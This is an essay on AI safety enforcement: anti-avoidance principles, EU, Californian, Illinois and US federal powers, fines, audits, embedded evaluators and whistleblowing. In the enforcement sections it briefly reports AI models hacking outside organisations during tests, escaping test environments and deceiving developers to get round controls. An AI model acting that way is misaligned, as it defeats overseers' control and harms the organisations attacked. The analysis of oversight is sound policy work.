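A general anti-avoidance rule, which in tax law targets transactions with little purpose except to save tax, might easily fail. Courts can narrow it or strike it down, as Poland's constitutional court did in 2004, about a year after the country's rule took effect. Companies can also ignore it, or invent extra schemes that they can give up in negotiations.

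In *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, Cowx and Kerr (2024) compared companies in countries that introduced or strengthened such a rule with companies elsewhere, before and after the change. Tax avoidance fell significantly, most of all among companies that had previously avoided the most tax and in countries where the taxpayer has to prove its case.

Cowx and Kerr's 2020 draft of *The general anti-avoidance rule*, which used a simpler method and data from 1998 to 2017, found that the share of profits companies reported as tax rose by at least two percentage points under the rule, or €2 million a year for a company with €100 million in profits. It also found that corporate tax revenue rose by 0.6 to 0.7 per cent of GDP. That is about a fifth of what rich countries typically collect from this tax, which seems too much for one rule and suggests that other changes contributed. Some of the larger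 effect on heavy avoiders may also be a statistical illusion, because companies with unusually low tax rates in one period tend to move back towards the average.

Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, studied 517 Chinese companies from 2006 to 2010 and found that avoidance fell after China introduced its rule in 2008. But China cut its main corporate tax rate from 33 to 25 per cent on the same day, which made avoidance less profitable.

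The international evidence is fairly good, and the finding on the burden of proof is directly relevant to McBarnet's objection. If a firm has to show that its arrangement is genuine, the authority no longer has to disprove the firm's claim of compliance before acting. The EU's Code already makes developers justify the risks they accept. A regulator could similarly make a developer explain why a weak test was adequate, and treat an unconvincing answer as grounds for action.

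### What principles cost

The main drawback of general anti-avoidance rules is uncertainty. Prebble and Prebble (2010), in *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach...*, start from the jurist A. V. Dicey's view that regular law should prevail over arbitrary power. A rule whose reach depends on what an official considers artificial fits badly with that view. Uncertainty can also discourage worthwhile activity along with avoidance schemes. *Anti Tax Avoidance Rules and the Real Effects on Foreign Direct Investment* warns that anti-avoidance rules may reduce real investment or move it to other countries, though it notes that there is little evidence on how much.

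Officials can reduce the uncertainty by ruling on arrangements in advance. British advisers often asked the tax authority about "hypothetical" transactions without naming the client. The authority learned about new schemes this way, but advisers learned a little more from each answer about where the boundary lay. An Australian government review in 1999 recommended a board to examine how officials applied the country's anti-avoidance rule. Such a board would limit officials' discretion, but McBarnet warns that the search for clarity can shrink a broad power back into a set of rules.

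The harm to people who relied on the text is harder to justify. Many of the Australian investors had followed professional advice, and critics said the tax office was changing the law retrospectively. A large AI developer has its own lawyers and can ask what the regulator expects, so it has less reason to complain of surprise, but it could still misread a vague principle in good faith.

How unfair this is depends largely on how the authority responds. Cancelling a tax benefit leaves a company roughly where an ordinary transaction would have left it, while a penalty leaves it worse off. An AI regulator could order a developer to repeat a weak test with more attempts and better tools. An honest developer would lose some time and money, and a dishonest one would also lose whatever it had hoped to gain from the low score. Fines are easier to defend when the developer has ignored a warning, or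 when its own documents show that it knew the test would miss the danger.

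## Powers and audits available to AI regulators

An enforcement pyramid works only if the regulator has a legal power for each step. The European Commission has nearly all of these powers on paper. American states can demand reports and sue for penalties but have few powers in between. The federal government has no general AI safety law to enforce, yet it has already made a company withdraw two models.

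| Step | European Union | California, New York and Illinois | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Regular reports; attorneys general can investigate | Voluntary sharing |
| Test the model | Yes, and developers must give access | No express power in the AI laws | Voluntary testing before release |
| Order changes | Yes | Mostly through the courts | No general power over AI models |
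| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation in California, with similar penalties in the other two | None specific to AI safety |
| Take a model off the market | Yes | Only through the courts | Export controls, used in June 2026 |

### The EU's first months of enforcement

The AI Office, which supervises the most capable models for the Commission, held talks with developers for a year before it could penalize them. It still prefers these "technical compliance dialogues" and may use formal powers where the dialogues are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

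The EU AI Office's powers under the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the main ones: Article 91 lets the Office demand documents, Article 92 lets it run its own evaluations, and Article 93 lets it request corrective measures. These measures can go as far as withdrawing or recalling a model.

The AI Office started by requesting documents. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August and adds that developers of the most capable models had to answer extra questions about their duties. Mills's (2026) *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* counts more than 30 recipients but gives the date as 1 September.

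OpenAI and Anthropic then received requests about the attack on Hugging Face and about an Anthropic model's break-ins at three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office found them insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

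*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. Officially, the Commission has only sent requests and is still assessing the replies. It has not announced a compulsory evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine.

The companies have a serious legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers such research. The Commission may have a stronger argument in OpenAI's case, because one of the models involved was on sale by the time the company disclosed the attack.

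Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer for giving an incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information. McBarnet objected to responsive regulation because a regulator has nothing to punish when a firm can plausibly argue that it complied. Article 101 partly solves this problem, because the Commission can fine a developer for falsely describing a weak test without proving that the test itself was illegal.

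### California's investigation of OpenAI

SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the incidents that developers must report, as METR lists them, involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls. Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal news site, says this category applies only outside testing, but the statute is a little broader, since it excludes only evaluations designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies. The deception is also reportable only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

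Attorney General Rob Bonta therefore relied on older laws, first to subpoena OpenAI and then to sue it. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If a company resists a subpoena, the attorney general has to ask a court to enforce it, which takes time. The EU's power to fine companies might avoid that delay.

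The complaint seeks binding orders as well as money, so a court could impose the corrective measures that SB 53 lacks. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Such a failure would resemble a breach of a safety framework, but a court could decide the claim on whether OpenAI misled the public.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before its models escaped but now wants a stronger law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, the state proposed baseline standards and independent testing.

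### A federal withdrawal without a published standard

The US government went almost straight to the most severe enforcement measures. In June 2026 it used export controls to keep Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market for 19 days. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's October article on the de facto licensing system.

A withdrawal can cost more than a large fine. If the withdrawn models bring in half of a company's revenue and customers do not switch to its other models, a 19-day withdrawal costs nine and a half days' revenue, which is close to the EU's maximum fine of about eleven days' revenue.

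The government's secrecy about its testing framework makes creative compliance harder, because a developer cannot design around a standard it has never seen. It also makes ordinary compliance harder, because an honest developer does not know which tests would satisfy officials. Outsiders cannot tell whether the officials acted on evidence of danger, and a future administration could use the same power against a company it disliked.

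Congress could replace this with a more regular system. Mills reports that on 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A 30-day violation could cost $7.5 million. Daily penalties also make stalling expensive because, unlike a fixed fine, they grow with each day of delay.

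### What the fines are worth

SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.37 million a day. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so even the smallest company with these duties earns it back in less than a day. The EU's ceiling grows with the company. It is the higher of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), and 3 per cent of a year's turnover is about eleven days' worth. Treating a euro as a dollar for simplicity:

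| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | Time to earn California's $1 million | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.37 million | 17.5 hours | $15 million |
| $5 billion | $13.7 million | 1 hour 45 minutes | $150 million |
| $50 billion | $137 million | 10.5 minutes | $1.5 billion |

A fine's deterrent effect depends on how much the developer gains from a weak test and how likely it is to be fined. Suppose a weak test lets a developer avoid a ten-day delay that would have cost it a tenth of its revenue for those days, equal to one day's revenue. If the chance of a fine is 20 per cent, because the regulator may miss the weak test or lose in court, the EU's maximum fine of 10.95 days' revenue has an expected cost of 2.2 days' revenue. The developer would therefore lose more on average than it gained from the weak test.

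California's maximum penalty for one violation comes to only $200,000 on average. To cancel the gain, the state would have to prove about seven violations by a company with $500 million in revenue, and about 685 by one with $50 billion. A court might treat a misleading report as one violation or treat each misleading statement in it as a separate violation, but it seems unlikely to find hundreds.

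The EU figure assumes the maximum fine. If the Commission normally imposed a third of that, the expected penalty would fall to about 0.7 of a day's revenue, and the weak test would again be profitable. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, so developers can only guess how large a typical fine would be.

The older law behind California's lawsuit may be more of a threat than SB 53, even though its maximum penalty per violation looks small. Xinhua reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. But courts can count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants under this law and a similar one on false advertising. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any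 profits from the alleged violations, which would remove the whole gain if a court could calculate it.

### Illinois's audits

Illinois's law requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the law as a significant step beyond California's and New York's. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents it as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. But the auditor checks only whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, and published the required reports.

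Such an audit could still settle disputes that outsiders cannot. An auditor with access to Google's records could determine which model Deep Think ran on in February 2026. At OpenAI, an auditor could check whether anyone had used the loss-of-control tiers. The audit report must explain material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and be signed by a named lead auditor.

The audit is much less useful against a developer that promised little, because a weak test can satisfy a vague framework, whereas a competitor that promised ten attempts and ran nine would have to explain the deviation. Audits therefore strengthen the existing incentive to make vague promises, unless customers or legislators learn to distrust clean audit reports on frameworks that promise little.

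According to METR, the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on its findings. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose another the next year. A flat fee of $2 million a year would meet the law's requirement on pay, but an auditor hoping to keep the client for five more years could still lose $10 million in future business by offending it. Gujarat's old system also had rules to keep auditors qualified and independent, and many auditors still reported false readings.

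The remedies from Gujarat look easier to apply to these audits than to safety evaluations. Checking whether a company followed its written procedures takes less specialised knowledge than testing a model for biological risks, so more firms could qualify as auditors, and the state could assign them at random. Pooling fees would also require few new arrangements, since Illinois will already charge developers a share of the cost of administering the law.

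In a back-check, a second auditor would repeat part of the first auditor's work. If a framework contained 60 commitments and the first auditor had overlooked five breaches, a second auditor who checked 12 commitments at random would have about a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one. With only one overlooked breach, the chance would be 20 per cent, so back-checks would detect repeated leniency much more reliably than a single lenient decision.

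Illinois could begin by giving a sample of full audit reports to auditors who do no work for the developers, without changing who hires the original auditors. Developers must send the state a redacted report, and officials may ask to see the full one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers recently gave outside evaluators much deeper access than any American law requires. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope.

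| | Who chooses the examiner | What the examiner studies | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | A wide range of internal information | METR, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Subjects agreed with each assessor | The assessor, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Illinois auditor | The developer | Whether the developer followed required procedures | The developer, which must publish a summary and redacted report within 30 days |
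| Experts under Article 92 | The Commission | The model, with access the developer must provide | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |

Embedded evaluators are well placed to detect weak elicitation. They can ask why staff stopped after one attempt, or notice that an earlier run gave a worse result. An auditor who visits once a year and checks documents against a framework could easily miss these signs.

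Their independence is harder to judge. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but redactions can still remove a lot, as they did from METR's October study of AI's effect on Anthropic's research. OpenAI's right to request delays may matter just as much. The company released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September, so a two-month delay could keep readers from learning about a model until its successor is on sale.

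Evaluators may also have financial conflicts of interest. METR has traditionally declined payment from the companies it evaluates, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Goodfire is a commercial company and may want developers as customers. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for the access it needs to do its work, and probably owes much of its reputation to that access.

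Evaluators are therefore in a weaker position than the bank examiners they are compared with. A bank examiner works for the government and the bank cannot end the arrangement, whereas an AI developer can withdraw voluntary access or decline to offer it. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without giving Britain's AI Security Institute prior access, shortly before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. She accepts that both decisions could have been made in good faith, but argues that the public should not have to rely on the company's good faith.

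The EU has a legal basis for firmer oversight. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes rules, in force since 10 August, on how developers must provide access for an Article 92 evaluation and how the Commission selects independent experts. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies. That would be closer to bank supervision, although American developers may resist having foreign officials in their research offices.

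### Whistleblowers, incident reports and repeat tests

Employees may know about problems that don't appear in any report, such as a test run that evaluators left out because they disliked the score. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing risk when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if no one has broken the law. It protects other employees in California only when they reasonably believe that the company has violated SB 53 or another law.

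This leaves a gap for creative compliance in particular, because an engineer outside the risk team who sees the company meet its framework with a deliberately weak test may have no illegal act to report. The engineer has a much better claim to protection if the company also described the test misleadingly. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who qualifies for protection.

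The remedy is also modest. An employee who suffers retaliation for a report about catastrophic risk can obtain an injunction and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight. Rewards could encourage reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. But 30 per cent of a $1 million penalty is $300,000, which may be far less than a senior researcher's shares in the company are worth.

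According to METR, Illinois law may protect disclosures to journalists and the public because one provision does not specify who must receive the report. The EU's AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints. EU law gives enforceable protection to employees whose contracts it governs, but most researchers at the largest American developers work outside the EU.

Incident reports can expose a bad assessment after the fact. If a developer said that its model could not escape a test environment and the model then did, the regulator has a specific claim to investigate. Developers must report the most urgent cases quickly. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU's Code allows two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure. California will start publishing incident information in 2027, but only in anonymised,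 aggregated form, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The public will therefore learn less than officials, and may see that incidents are rising without knowing which company's assurances have failed.

Watchdog groups have found several apparent breaches by comparing public documents. But they cannot sue under SB 53, which only the attorney general can enforce, and they have no right to a company's records. They can at least complain to the AI Office, which does have that right.

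Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but outsiders normally get only the version with safeguards. A regulator can come closer to a real back-check if it can demand a version without the usual refusals, as the EU may be able to under Article 92 of the AI Act.

A regulator would also need to apply the same scoring rules to every developer. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted a refusal as a success, assuming the model might have been able to do the task. Martino Lena treats this as a defensible choice about which error to prefer. If a model completes 30 tasks out of 100 and refuses another 20, its score is 50 per cent under OpenAI's rule and 30 per cent if refusals count as failures. A regulator that compared scores produced under different rules could mistake a developer that scores cautiously for one with a more dangerous model.

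### Who could do the checking

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such choices and require developers to explain each choice. Developers would remain free to choose, but officials could see which ones consistently chose differently from the rest. Some would no doubt answer with standard phrases. Even so, officials could compare five developers more easily if all of them had to explain how they treat refusals than if each could decide whether to mention it.

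Uuk reports that The Future Society and other groups have asked the EU in an open letter to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and evaluation results, and to use its full range of powers if necessary.

The main obstacle is probably a shortage of specialist staff. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. They can call on a scientific panel, which the European Commission convened on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, but most of its members have other jobs in universities. Paying another 40 specialists €200,000 each would cost €8 million a year, just over half of the lowest maximum fine a developer could face. Recruiting people who could work for a leading developer instead would be much harder than funding their salaries.

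Developers, evaluators and regulators also draw on the same small community. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists 18 writers and advisers. One has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the Californian office that receives SB 53 reports. An examiner who may soon want a job at a company has some reason not to embarrass it, though these moves are not evidence of bias. Waiting periods before examiners can join companies would help, but they would make public jobs less attractive, and the state needs people who understand the subject.

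Licensed private regulators might get round the limits on public pay by offering competitive salaries. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, proposed that the government set the results it wanted and license private firms to supervise developers. Each developer would have to buy supervision from one of these firms, which could improve their methods faster than a legislature could.

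Developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient private regulator. The government is supposed to prevent this by checking results and revoking licences, but catastrophes are too rare to show which regulators supervise well. The market would also be tiny. With six developers and three regulators, each regulator would have about two clients and could lose half its income by upsetting one. Assigning regulators at random and paying them from a common fund would reduce that pressure. Licensing would reduce the number of experts the government had to hire, but it would still need some to check the regulators' results.

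Every option increases the risk of leaks, because it gives more people access to weights, unpublished methods or instructions for a weapon. Illinois lets developers restrict copying and require auditors to work on the company's premises, which seems reasonable as long as the auditors can still leave with their conclusions. A regulator could ask for the same arrangement and limit the most dangerous material to a few cleared specialists. A developer could then legitimately restrict what examiners copy or publish, but would have much less reason to stop them from seeing how it ran a test.
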